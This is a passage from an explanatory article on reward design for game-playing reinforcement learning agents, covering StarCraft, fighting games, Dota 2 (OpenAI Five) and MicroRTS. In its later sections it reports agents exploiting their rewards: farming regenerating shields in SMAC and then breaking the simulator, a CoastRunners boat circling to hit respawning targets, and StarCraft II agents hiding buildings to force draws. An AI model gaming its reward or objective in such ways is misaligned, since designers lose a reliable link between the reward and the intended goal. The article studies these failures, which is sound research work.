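where the enemy has *M* units and the agent has *N*. In the skirmish, a hit point lost by B then counts for 1/2 and one lost by A for 1/4, so A's rewards become 15, 12.5 and 2.5. The third volley, which earned nothing under the plain difference, now has a positive reward. A side with many weak units can therefore afford to lose more health than it could under the plain difference.

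*StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* balances unequal armies differently, by multiplying the agent's own losses by the ratio of the enemy's total hit points to the agent's. If the enemy has twice as much health, each hit point the agent loses counts double. The penalty for losing the whole army then equals the reward for destroying the whole enemy army, apart from a multiplier for the units' attack strength. The reward function also subtracts 0.5 when a unit moves in a direction where there are no other units, which discourages units from wandering off.

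*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) used damage inflicted minus half the damage taken as the reward, plus 10 points for each kill. For a win, the team received 200 points plus its remaining total health. In the skirmish, A's rewards would be 40, 25 and 255. Counting damage taken at half weight makes the team more willing to trade damage, while the points for remaining health make a win worth more when the team takes less damage.

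A shared health reward does not show which unit deserves the credit. If one of A's units stood idle while the others won, all four would receive the same reward. Peng and colleagues gave each unit its own reward, which counts only the allies and enemies that the unit is currently interacting with. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* kept one reward for the whole team and changed the learning algorithm instead. During training, a value network that takes the whole battlefield as input estimates how good a unit's action was compared with that unit's other options, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

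### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge reward

The default reward in SMAC, the set of StarCraft II battles introduced earlier, is the damage reward with bonuses. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as a single formula, which in the notation used here is

$$r_t = (E_{t-1} - E_t) + 10\,K_t + 200\,W_t$$

Some units also have shields, which an attacker must remove before damaging their health. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight copy of the environment, counts shields as part of the enemy's total and describes how SMAC scales rewards. SMAC divides each reward by the largest sum the team could earn and multiplies it by 20, so a perfect battle should give a return of about 20. In the skirmish, the largest sum is 80 + 20 + 200 = 300, so A's rewards of 50, 30 and 220 become 3.3, 2.0 and 14.7.

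The win bonus is two-thirds of the maximum reward in this small battle, but its share falls as the enemy army grows. Against 24 units with 40 health each, the team could earn 960 points for damage, 240 for kills and 200 for winning, so the win bonus would be only 14% of the total. A team that killed 23 of the 24 units and then died would lose the battle but still earn more than 80% of the maximum.

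The default formula has no term for the team's own health, but the team still has a reason to protect its units, because dead units cannot deal damage or help to win. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that SMAC agents rewarded for damage and kills learned to withdraw wounded units and to hit and run. Usunier and colleagues penalized their agents for damage taken, but none of the models they tried learned to move efficiently, for example by taking a badly hurt unit out of the fight. The two projects used different games and algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that a term for the agents' own health is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to protect units.

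#### Healing and the absolute value

SMAC's reward formula does not show it, but according to *UneVEn* (2020), the code takes the absolute value of the damage and kill terms. If an enemy's shields recover by 8 points during a step in which nobody hits it, the change is -8, but the team receives +8. Removing 8 shield points and letting them grow back would therefore earn 16 points without any progress. Under the health-difference reward it would earn 0, because the recovery cancels the damage.

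*UneVEn* suggests that this may harm learning, since agents can receive a positive reward when enemies regain health. It tested settings without the absolute value, in which the penalty for losing an ally was either zero or half the reward for killing an enemy. On some maps, these settings led to better results than the default. The setting with no penalty is more informative, because it differs from the default only in how it treats enemy recovery. Recovery also allows a team's return to exceed the intended maximum of 20, as *SMAClite* notes, because the team can be rewarded more than once for removing the same shield points.

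#### Damage rewards against win-loss rewards

Samvelyan and colleagues used the default reward in all their experiments, so they did not measure how much it helps compared with SMAC's win-loss option. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard in most tasks". This fits the MicroRTS experiments described earlier, in which most agents trained on sparse rewards learned little.

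*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses both kinds of reward in the same three battles. In the sparse version, the only reward is +1 for defeating every enemy. The dense version gives an agent +1 when it damages an enemy, -1 when its own health falls, and +200 when all the enemies are dead. It counts hits rather than hit points, so an agent earns the same reward for light damage as for heavy damage.

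Hand-made dense rewards are still common. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) used them in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* to train the standard agents in a comparison that included six battles from SMAX, a newer environment modelled on SMAC. Their own method has no reward function. Instead, the designer specifies a target state, and the agent learns to estimate which actions make reaching it more likely. Across 18 tasks, most of them outside StarCraft, this method did at least as well as the agents with dense rewards on 12. An agent can therefore get frequent feedback without health and damage rewards, though the designer still has to choose a suitable target state.

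### Health rewards in fighting games

In a fighting game, each player usually controls one character with one health bar, and a player whose bar reaches zero loses. Health is therefore closely linked to the result, and designers can use it to influence how an agent fights.

Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for one-on-one duels in the commercial game Blade & Soul. Each fighter starts with 10 health, and the agents received +10 for a win or -10 for a loss in addition to the health-difference reward. From these two rewards, before discounting, a player who wins by knockout with 4 health left receives 14, and one who barely wins receives just over 10. A player who loses by knockout always receives less than -10, so even the narrowest knockout win is worth over 20 points more than the narrowest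 knockout loss.

The health reward was especially important early in a duel because of discounting. An average duel lasted 1,200 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and Oh and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.995 per step. At the first step, the 10 points for winning such a duel are worth about 0.02 (10 × 0.995¹²⁰⁰), while the reward for a hit that lands one second into the duel keeps 95% of its value.

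They then trained three agents with different styles. They changed the weights on health and subtracted two penalties from the reward, a small one for every step and another that grew with the distance to the opponent.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of own health to enemy health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
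| Average length of a duel | 66.6 seconds | 91.7 seconds | 179.9 seconds |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

With weights of 6:4, the defensive agent breaks even only if it deals 1.5 points of damage for every point it takes. Its duels lasted almost exactly three minutes, the time limit. But its penalties also differed from those of the other two agents, so the experiment does not show how much the health weights alone affected its style. The aggressive and balanced agents had the same health weights, so the difference between them must come from the two penalties.

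The aggressive agent's striking record covers only 12 duels. Oh and colleagues found in interviews that human fatigue partly explained it, because players often need a short break between exchanges and this agent never gave them one.

*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) also used different rewards to produce different opponents. One agent's reward favoured hitting the opponent above all else, another balanced attack and defence, and a third favoured striking while the opponent was mid-move. All three received rewards for the result and a penalty to discourage stalling.

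*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on several classic fighting games, makes aggression an adjustable setting. As *Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula, the reward is

$$r_t = \alpha\big[\lambda\,(E_{t-1} - E_t) - (H_{t-1} - H_t) + \text{bonus}\big]$$

Here α sets the overall scale, and λ sets how much damage dealt counts relative to damage taken. The bonus comes only at the end. The winner's bonus increases with its remaining health, and the loser's decreases with the opponent's remaining health. The default λ is 3 in Street Fighter II, Fatal Fury 2 and Mortal Kombat, and 1 in Street Fighter III and The King of Fighters '97. The designers chose these values because they worked well in practice.

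When λ is 3, an agent gains from any exchange in which it takes less than three times the damage it deals. Two agents that trade equal blows both earn a positive reward, so for these terms one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. The setting does not affect which player earns more in a single round. If A deals damage $D_A$ and B deals $D_B$, the gap between their rewards before the bonus is

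$$\alpha\big[(\lambda D_A - D_B) - (\lambda D_B - D_A)\big] = \alpha(\lambda + 1)(D_A - D_B)$$

With equal starting health, the player who wins by knockout has dealt more damage and so earns more for any positive λ. Over many rounds, however, the player who wins more often can earn less. Suppose each player starts a round with 100 health, and A wins six rounds with 10 health left but loses four in which B keeps 80. A deals 60 more damage than B across its six wins, but B deals 320 more than A across the other four rounds, so B earns more before the bonus.

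## How did OpenAI Five combine winning with other rewards?

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, controlled a team of five characters called heroes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, team OG, in two straight games. It had trained on about 45,000 years of play against itself over ten months, according to *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019).

Berner and colleagues write that the goal was to maximize the probability of beating professional players. The training reward combined winning with 20 other signals, including gold, health and the destruction of buildings. Team members designed this reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018, and OpenAI attributes the system's improvement since then to eight times more training compute.

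### The weights

Besides the heroes, each team has a steady stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold and experience, which make a hero stronger. Towers and barracks stand between a team and the enemy's main building. The main rewards were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
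| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Change in a hero's health | 2 for the whole health bar | That hero |
| A hero's death | -1 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | -0.6 | The hero that makes the kill |
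| Landing the killing blow on a creep | -0.16 | The hero that lands it |

The negative rewards for kills correct for double counting. A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which are already rewarded, so the negative reward only reduces the total. Killing a creep still earns about 0.4 points overall.

OpenAI Five's reward for attacking buildings combines a damage reward with a bonus for destroying them, much like the SMAC reward. A team earns two-thirds of the points as the building loses health and the last third when it is destroyed. For a barracks, that is up to 4 points for damage and another 2 for its destruction.

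At the start of a match, OpenAI Five's reward gives a hero as many points for collecting about 830 gold as for winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents for MicroRTS, uses a similar reward and notes that in both systems an agent can earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning. Its own reward gives 10 points for a win and 4 for each combat unit produced, so producing three units earns more than winning. It avoids making the reward for winning much larger because of anecdotal evidence that very large rewards make learning algorithms perform worse.

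Later systems for Honor of Kings, a Tencent game of the same type, combined similar rewards. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) uses the same weights as OpenAI Five for health, gold, deaths and kills, but triples the weight on experience. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sorts its rewards into five groups, including one for winning, and trains a separate value estimate for each, which made the agent stronger than a single estimate did. The finished system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals.

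### The health curve

OpenAI Five's health reward doesn't count every hit point equally. If a hero has a fraction *x* of its health left, that health is worth two points times

$$f(x) = \frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

The function is 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a healthy one, but at half health it is 0.72. A hero that falls from full health to half therefore loses 0.56 points, and a hero that falls from half health to zero loses 1.44. Broken down by quarters, the losses are:

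| Health lost | Points lost |
|---|---|
| From 100% to 75% | 0.25 |
| From 75% to 50% | 0.31 |
| From 50% to 25% | 0.50 |
| From 25% to 0% | 0.93 |

Per hit point, the last sliver of health is worth five times as much as the first.

The curve fits the game better than a plain sum because a wounded hero can still fight, retreat and recover. Losing health matters mainly because it brings the hero closer to death, which takes it out of play for a while. A plain sum would give two heroes at half health the same score as one healthy hero and one dead one. The curve gives the wounded pair 2.9 points and the other pair 2, before the one-point penalty for the death.

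The formula also expresses a hero's health as a fraction of its maximum rather than in hit points, so a fragile hero's life counts as much as that of a hero with three times the maximum health.

Berner and colleagues set the curve once and never tuned it. They report no comparison with a plain sum, so the case for the curve rests on reasoning about the game. The curve doesn't seem to have made the agent overly cautious. Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health, while OpenAI Five appeared to distinguish precisely when an attack with a badly wounded hero was worth the risk.

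### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

Most of the rewards on the list don't have to come at the other team's expense. In self-play, both teams could collect gold and experience for as long as the match lasted. To remove this incentive, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward:

$$r_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{enemy}} \rho_j$$

where $\rho_i$ is the reward that hero *i* earns from the list. The rewards of all ten heroes now add up to zero. OpenAI (2018), in its announcement *OpenAI Five*, gives the purpose as preventing the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". If every hero in the match gains 1,000 gold, each would receive 6 points without the subtraction and receives 0 with it. A team gains from gold only by collecting more than its opponents.

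The subtraction also meant the designers didn't need a separate reward for damaging enemy heroes. If an enemy hero at half health dies, it loses 1.44 points for its health and 1 for its death, so the enemy average falls by 0.49 and each hero on the other team gains that amount. In the same way, a team loses points when it loses a tower, and each of its heroes loses 5 points when it loses the game.

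Making a reward zero-sum doesn't make it a win-loss reward, because a team can lead in gold for most of a match and still lose.

### Team spirit

Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, so the designers had to decide whose actions a reward should reinforce. Sharing every reward hides which hero earned it, as in the StarCraft battles. But if each hero receives only its own rewards, no hero is rewarded for giving up gold that a teammate could use better.

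OpenAI used a mixture, controlled by a number τ between 0 and 1 that the team called "team spirit":

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reward of the five heroes on the team. Suppose one hero earns 6 points for gold and the others earn nothing. At τ = 0, that hero keeps all 6. At τ = 0.3, that hero gets 4.56 and each teammate gets 0.36. At τ = 1, all five get 1.2. The team's total is 6 in each case.

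Raising τ also changes the relative weight of the rewards. Every hero receives the full reward for winning or for destroying a barracks, so sharing leaves those amounts unchanged. But a hero loses 1 point for its own death at τ = 0 and only 0.2 at τ = 1. With full sharing, at τ = 1, buildings and victory therefore count five times as much relative to a hero's own gold, health and survival as they do at τ = 0.

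During the main training run, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues wanted the agent to end up at 1 because the whole team's success matters most, but they found that lower values gave a clearer learning signal early on. They tested this in small training runs and measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system. On their scale, an agent that plays at random has a rating of 0, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of matches. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the start, but by ratings of 150 to 175, τ = 0.5 was best. The tests stopped well before professional level, so it is still a hypothesis that τ = 1 works best later.

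### Scaling rewards by game time

Heroes become much more powerful over a match. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening can later kill many with a single stroke, so most of the gold, experience and kills come late. Left uncorrected, the learning algorithm would concentrate on the end of the match. (Usunier and colleagues faced the reverse problem in StarCraft battles, where the largest rewards came at the start.)

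OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where *T* is the number of minutes since the match began. Each ten minutes removes 40% of a reward's remaining value:

| Minutes played | Barracks | Hero's death | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | -1.00 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | -0.60 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | -0.36 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.3 | -0.22 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.6 | -0.10 | 5 |

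Destroying a barracks is worth more than winning only in the first three and a half minutes, when the heroes are far too weak to do it. After 30 minutes, a win is worth almost four times as much as a barracks. The scaling was meant to protect learning about the opening, but it also increases the relative weight of winning as the match goes on.

Discounting reduces the value of a distant win. With the 180-second horizon that OpenAI used early in training, a win ten minutes away counts for only 0.18 points at the time of a decision. Thirty minutes into the match, a barracks that the team could destroy immediately would count for seven times as much. With the longest horizon in the main run, 840 seconds, the same win counts for 2.4 points, more than the barracks. Lengthening the horizon therefore brought the agent's objective closer to winning, even though the reward weights stayed the same.

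The scaling might also encourage early aggression, because destroying the same tower earns a larger reward at 10 minutes than at 20. Early versions of OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and they either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced the agent's style, but they didn't test which part was responsible. They modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee that added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged doesn't apply here, so they couldn't rely on it to rule out such effects.

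### Training on the result alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent without any of the intermediate rewards. To their surprise, it learned to play fairly well, reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155. A scripted bot that could beat beginners, but not experienced amateurs, was rated about 100, so the trained agent should win almost every match against it. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254.

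The agent needed far more experience than the shaped baseline to reach a given level. Berner and colleagues watched its matches and judged that it played less effectively at the beginning of a match but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The noise that a long horizon adds is the more likely cause of the weak opening. Discounting is unlikely to be the main cause, because this run's one-hour horizon preserved about half the value of a win at the first decision.

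The experiment shows that intermediate rewards weren't necessary for learning to play Dota 2 at a moderate level. It is less informative about how much they helped, because the shaped baseline also had a shorter horizon of 180 seconds, and the extra noise from the other run's longer horizon may account for some of the slowdown. Giving both runs the short horizon would not have been a fair test either, because the agent without intermediate rewards would have received almost no signal for most of the match. A shaped run with a one-hour horizon would have helped to separate the effects of reward and horizon.

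The comparison was also small, since Berner and colleagues describe only one run without the intermediate rewards. Four runs of their usual baseline differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points, so luck can't explain the agent's lead over the scripted bot. But the agent ended far below professional level, and nobody knows whether it would have caught up with more training. The experiment also removed all the intermediate rewards together, so it can't isolate the contribution of any one of them, such as health.

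An earlier experiment on one-against-one Dota 2 gave a similar picture. OpenAI found that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while partway through. It reached the level of semi-professional players, with a TrueSkill of 70, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. (These ratings are not comparable with those for the five-player game.)

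Straka and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in Generals.io, with four runs for each type of reward. After 24 hours of training, the runs with shaped rewards led those with the win-loss reward by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of matches. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, enough to win about 63% of matches, and the best win-loss run was rated above two of the four shaped runs. Generals.io is a much simpler game than Dota 2, so the gap may take longer to close there, if it closes at all.

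### Rewards that needed repair

At one stage, the agents habitually moved as a group of five in a single lane, one of the three paths that connect the bases, and fought anyone they met. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to certain lanes at random and subtracting 0.15 points from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere, until a randomly chosen time in the match. At that rate, a hero lost as much reward in about 33 seconds outside its lanes as it would gain from a win. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without these assignments and found that they had little benefit, so the penalty may have been unnecessary.

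A reward also has no effect if the agent never earns it. Each hero received 5 points when its team gained the Aegis, an item that brings a dead hero back to life. To get it, a team must kill Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early in training, the agents were too weak to do this and learned to stay away, and they would have kept avoiding Roshan even after they became strong enough. OpenAI solved this by changing the game instead of the reward, giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training match so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

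Other problems were plain mistakes. The version that beat amateur teams in 2018 had trained with a bug that gave a hero a large negative reward for reaching level 25. OpenAI concluded that an agent can beat good human players even when its code has serious hidden bugs. Strong play is therefore poor evidence that a reward function is correct.

When OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the code, the agent's reward and skill both fell once its heroes began using a powerful item called Divine Rapier. A hero that dies drops the Rapier, and anyone can pick it up, including an enemy. OpenAI solved the problem by banning the item. The original agent had not encountered the Rapier until team spirit had reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this protected it. When heroes keep most of their own rewards, an item that changes hands may make those rewards too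 erratic for the value function to predict.

Designers still have to fix rewards in this way. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for battles between teams of five, combines a reward of +1 or -1 for the result with small rewards for damage, kills and healing. Under an earlier version of the reward, teams learned to hide in their home zone, and most of the healing went to allies who were already at full health. The current version penalizes agents for standing in their home zone and rewards only healing that restores missing health.

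While debugging OpenAI Five, a team member discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its matches against the unmodified version. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. Berner and colleagues don't know why zero was a better value, and every random change they tried made the agent worse. They think months of training missed the improvement because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same, so training didn't favor the change.

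## How does a health or score reward mislead an agent?

In the standard textbook example of a misleading proxy reward, a designer gives a chess program points for capturing pieces, since players who capture more pieces usually win. The program might then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. The textbook advice is to reward only winning and to put knowledge about how to win elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

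Health and score rewards can mislead an agent in four main ways. A health total doesn't show how many units are still fighting. A penalty for losses discourages the agent from battles and sacrifices that would help it win. If the enemy can heal, the agent can collect points for damage indefinitely. And many small rewards can add up to more than the reward for winning.

### Equal totals, unequal armies

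In the worked skirmish example, both sides started with equal health, but the four weak units won. Splitting their first volley did not reduce their immediate reward, but it made them lose 10 more health later.

The number of units matters because each one shoots until it dies. Suppose an army has *N* units with *h* health each, and the enemy kills them one at a time. All *N* units fire while the first is under attack, *N* - 1 fire while the second is, and so on. The total number of shots is then roughly proportional to

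$$h\,\big[N + (N-1) + \dots + 1\big] = h\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

At the start of the skirmish, this index is 200 for side A and 120 for side B, although their health totals are equal. After the first volley, B has 40 health left. B's index is 40 if one unit holds all of it and 60 if two units share it.

In a larger battle, a damage reward can even be highest for a poor volley. Usunier and colleagues give a Marine 40 hit points and 6 damage per shot, so killing one takes seven shots. In their battle of 15 Marines against 16, the agent could aim its first volley in several ways:

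| Targets of the 15 shots | Enemy health removed | Enemies killed | Damage the surviving enemies can deal in a volley |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one enemy | 40 | 1 | 90 |
| Seven at one enemy, seven at another, one at a third | 86 | 2 | 84 |
| Each at a different enemy | 90 | 0 | 96 |

According to Usunier and colleagues, winning such battles usually requires concentrating fire without aiming more units at an enemy than are needed to kill it, as in the middle row. The damage reward correctly gives a low value to wasting eight shots on a dead Marine, but it gives the most points for spreading the fire, which kills nobody.

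A bonus of 10 points per kill would correct the order, because the three volleys would then earn 50, 106 and 90. OpenAI Five's health curve would also help. With that curve, side B in the skirmish would lose 2 points when A killed one unit and only 1.12 when A halved the health of both.

An agent that looks far enough ahead can avoid this mistake without either correction. Spreading fire gains 4 points in the first volley but exposes the agent's Marines to 12 more points of damage in the next. Under the health-difference reward, the extra damage more than cancels the gain. The uneven distribution of health therefore causes the most trouble when the agent discounts future rewards heavily, its value estimates are poor, or a time limit ends the battle early.

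Health totals also leave out things that decide a full match, such as where the enemy's buildings are. One version of the agent in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* won 66 of 100 matches against the level-7 built-in opponent but only 39 of 100 against the weaker level-5 one. Many of the matches it didn't win at the lower levels were draws, because it did not find and destroy every enemy building. A version that could also order its army to attack a list of fixed positions won all 100 matches at level 5.

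### Losses that are worth taking

An own-health reward favours avoiding every fight, and adding the enemy's losses to the reward reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Suppose the agent's army has 100 health and the enemy's has 60, and each side would lose 60 in a fight. The agent would win with 40 health left, but its total health-difference reward would be 60 - 60 = 0, the same as if it never fought. If each point of its own health counted 1.5 times as much as a point of the enemy's, its reward for the fight would be 60 - 90 = -30. It would then do better by avoiding the fight, unless it also received more than 30 points for winning.

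A health or score reward misleads an agent more when a loss brings a benefit only later, as when units take casualties to capture a strategic position. Goodman and colleagues compare such situations to "deceptive" games, in which pursuing the immediate reward leads away from victory.

Discounting can lead an agent to reject a worthwhile sacrifice. Suppose an agent would lose 40 health by taking a hill now but save 100 health later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, the 100 points are worth less than 40 if they arrive more than 91 actions later. An agent that acts three times a second would therefore reject the attack if the benefit took longer than about 30 seconds to appear.

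The penalty for wandering off in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* can create its own problem, because it also applies to a unit that crosses empty ground to attack the enemy from behind. The penalty is 0.5, and the reward function divides health changes by 10, so when the two armies have equal health, the penalty equals the loss from 5 points of damage.

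In some games, the designer cares about casualties as well as winning. Goodman and colleagues note that a military wargame can have several aims, such as achieving an outcome while minimizing casualties and economic cost. Human players sometimes gamble everything on the last turn, even when this would leave their forces badly exposed if the war continued. Goodman and colleagues think AI agents are particularly prone to this unless the designer specifies the reward carefully. A win-loss reward would encourage such a gamble because it gives no value to units that survive the match. In these games, a health term represents part of the designer's goal as well as being a way to speed up learning.

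But the designer still has to choose how many casualties a victory is worth. Researchers can train several policies that make different trade-offs, instead of fixing one set of weights. One policy might keep casualties and fuel use low, while another might destroy as much of the enemy force as possible but lose more units and use more fuel.

### The StarCraft II agents that only mined

The Blizzard score is similarly biased against fighting. It falls when the agent loses units or buildings but doesn't change when the agent destroys the enemy's. Spending resources on a soldier doesn't change the score either, because the soldier's value replaces the resources spent, but the score falls if the soldier later dies in battle.

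Vinyals and colleagues tested this score as a reward in 2017, alongside a win-loss reward of 1, 0 or -1. Their agents played full matches of StarCraft II on Abyssal Reef, a map from ranked online play. Both sides played the Terran faction, and the opponent was the easiest built-in AI. If neither side had won after 30 minutes, the match ended in a draw.

The researchers tried three network designs. For each method, they ran 100 experiments with different learning settings, each lasting 600 million agent steps. At 180 actions a minute, that is more than six years of continuous play, or about 110,000 matches of the maximum length. None of the agents learned to win a match under either reward.

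Most of the agents trained on the score kept their starting workers mining and built no more units or structures. The score gave them no direct reason to attack. Even an agent that maximized the score might avoid winning quickly, because a victory ends the match and stops its mining income.

These agents also failed to maximize the score, although building more workers would have increased their income. In a separate mini-game, the reward was the amount of resources collected in a limited time, so the reward and the goal were the same. Only the best agent in that game learned to build more workers. It collected 3,978 units of resources on average, compared with 6,880 for a novice human tester and 7,566 for a top-ranked player. The full-match agents therefore had a reward that did not require attacking and a learning algorithm too weak to do well even on that reward.

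The most successful agent trained on the win-loss reward instead learned to lift off its Terran buildings and fly them out of the enemy's reach. The easy opponent struggled to destroy them within the 30-minute limit, so the agent avoided constant losses by forcing draws.

This was a sensible response to the reward. If an agent can force a draw, it receives 0. If it fights instead and wins with probability *p*, its average reward is

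$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

If we ignore draws in matches where the agent fights, fighting is better only if it wins more than half of them, and an agent that has never won has no evidence that it would. Counting a timeout as a loss would have removed the incentive to hide the buildings. But an agent that still couldn't win would then have received -1 in every match, leaving it no difference in reward to learn from.

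The unwanted strategy of flying buildings came partly from the designers' time limit, since in an ordinary match it would only delay defeat. It is a less serious failure than the mining because, under the experiment's rules, a draw is better than a loss, but a high score does not count as a result.

In the 2017 experiment, the score and the match result both produced zero wins as training rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the score was worse. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* offered a more useful comparison a year later. Its agent played on a smaller map and could build only two kinds of combat unit. It chose among short sequences of actions taken from expert replays, such as the steps needed to construct a building. One part of the agent managed the base, another managed the army, and a controller switched between them every eight seconds.

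Agents could win often enough in this simpler task for the researchers to compare rewards. Against the level-2 opponent, a higher Blizzard score did not necessarily mean a higher win rate, because an agent trying to raise its score might miss its best opportunity to win by ignoring a chance to attack the enemy base.

A win-loss reward worked about as well as a hand-designed reward against weak opponents, but did relatively poorly against level 7, the strongest opponent that didn't cheat. This fits the earlier argument that a predictable result contains little information.

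The hand-designed reward combined the match result, a time penalty, and frequent rewards for things like workers, buildings and army size. The best version of the agent won 93 of 100 matches at level 7. It had started training against easier opponents, so the reward was only partly responsible for that result.

The researchers also built a version of the combined reward from separate components of the Blizzard score. The part of the agent that managed the army received points for the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed, which the overall score does not count. This version did only slightly worse than the best one. So the game's statistics could still be useful when the designers chose suitable ones and included the match result in the reward.

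### Enemies that heal

If enemies can recover health, an agent rewarded for damage can keep earning points by hurting the same enemy each time it recovers. The reward adds points when the enemy loses health but subtracts none when the health comes back.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each point of damage it deals and 200 points for winning. Its last enemy has 40 health and heals 5 health a second. The agent's whole army could kill this enemy at once, for a total of 240 points. Instead, the agent has one unit deal 5 damage a second. The enemy's health stays the same, and the agent earns 300 points in 60 seconds.

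The agent can do even better by killing the enemy after the 60 seconds, for a total of 540. With discounting, it gains by waiting one more step whenever

$$c > (1 - \gamma)\,V$$

where *c* is the reward for a step of shooting without killing, and *V* is the reward for finishing the battle. If each step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, waiting earns 5 points and delaying the 240 points costs only 2.4. The best strategy is then to prolong the battle until just before the time limit and win at the last moment. An agent that misjudges the limit loses a battle it could have won immediately.

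Under the health-difference reward, the healing would cancel the damage, so the agent would have no reason to wait.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that were misled by their reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. They faced units of the Protoss faction, whose shields regenerate. When the agents had a chance to kill these units, they repeatedly let the shields recover and then attacked again.

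The default win bonus of 200 points was not necessarily enough to stop this. A team that removed 50 shield points per cycle would match the bonus after four cycles. The absolute value in SMAC's code, described earlier, would increase the team's reward further, because the team would also receive points while the shields grew back.

*AI Finds A Way* reports that a patch later closed this loophole, and that the agents then broke the simulator itself. The patch may not have removed every repeated reward, since *SMAClite* still described one in 2023.

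#### The boat that circled a lagoon

An agent can exploit any source of reward that renews itself, not just health. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

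The researchers assumed that an agent earning a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent's average score was 20% higher than human players' scores.

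The reappearing targets have the same effect as an enemy that heals. The agent gains points when it hits a target and loses none when the target reappears, so it can keep scoring without getting closer to the finish.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to driving in circles. In OpenAI's account, however, the agent received the score instead of a reward for finishing the race, so it had even less reason to finish than an agent that received both.

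### Small rewards that outweigh a win

If the reward for the result is small, even a limited number of other rewards can add up to more, which can lead an agent to prefer something other than winning.

The reward in *Gym-μRTS* makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | +10 |
| Drawing | 0 |
| Losing | -10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting one unit of resources | +1 |
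| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

A win is worth 20 points more than a loss. If an agent makes 21 more attacks in a loss than in a win, and everything else is equal, it collects more reward for the loss.

The reward for attacking is an especially indirect proxy. An attack takes five game frames to complete, but the agent receives a point for it on the first frame. The agent also earns the same point for attacking a weak unit as for attacking the enemy's base, because the reward doesn't depend on how much damage the attack does.

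Discounting makes the result matter even less. *Gym-μRTS* uses a discount factor of 0.99, so the 20-point difference between a win and a loss is worth less than 1 point when the end of the match is more than 298 steps away. At that distance, one immediate attack counts for more than the difference between winning and losing. Training matches could last up to 2,000 game frames.

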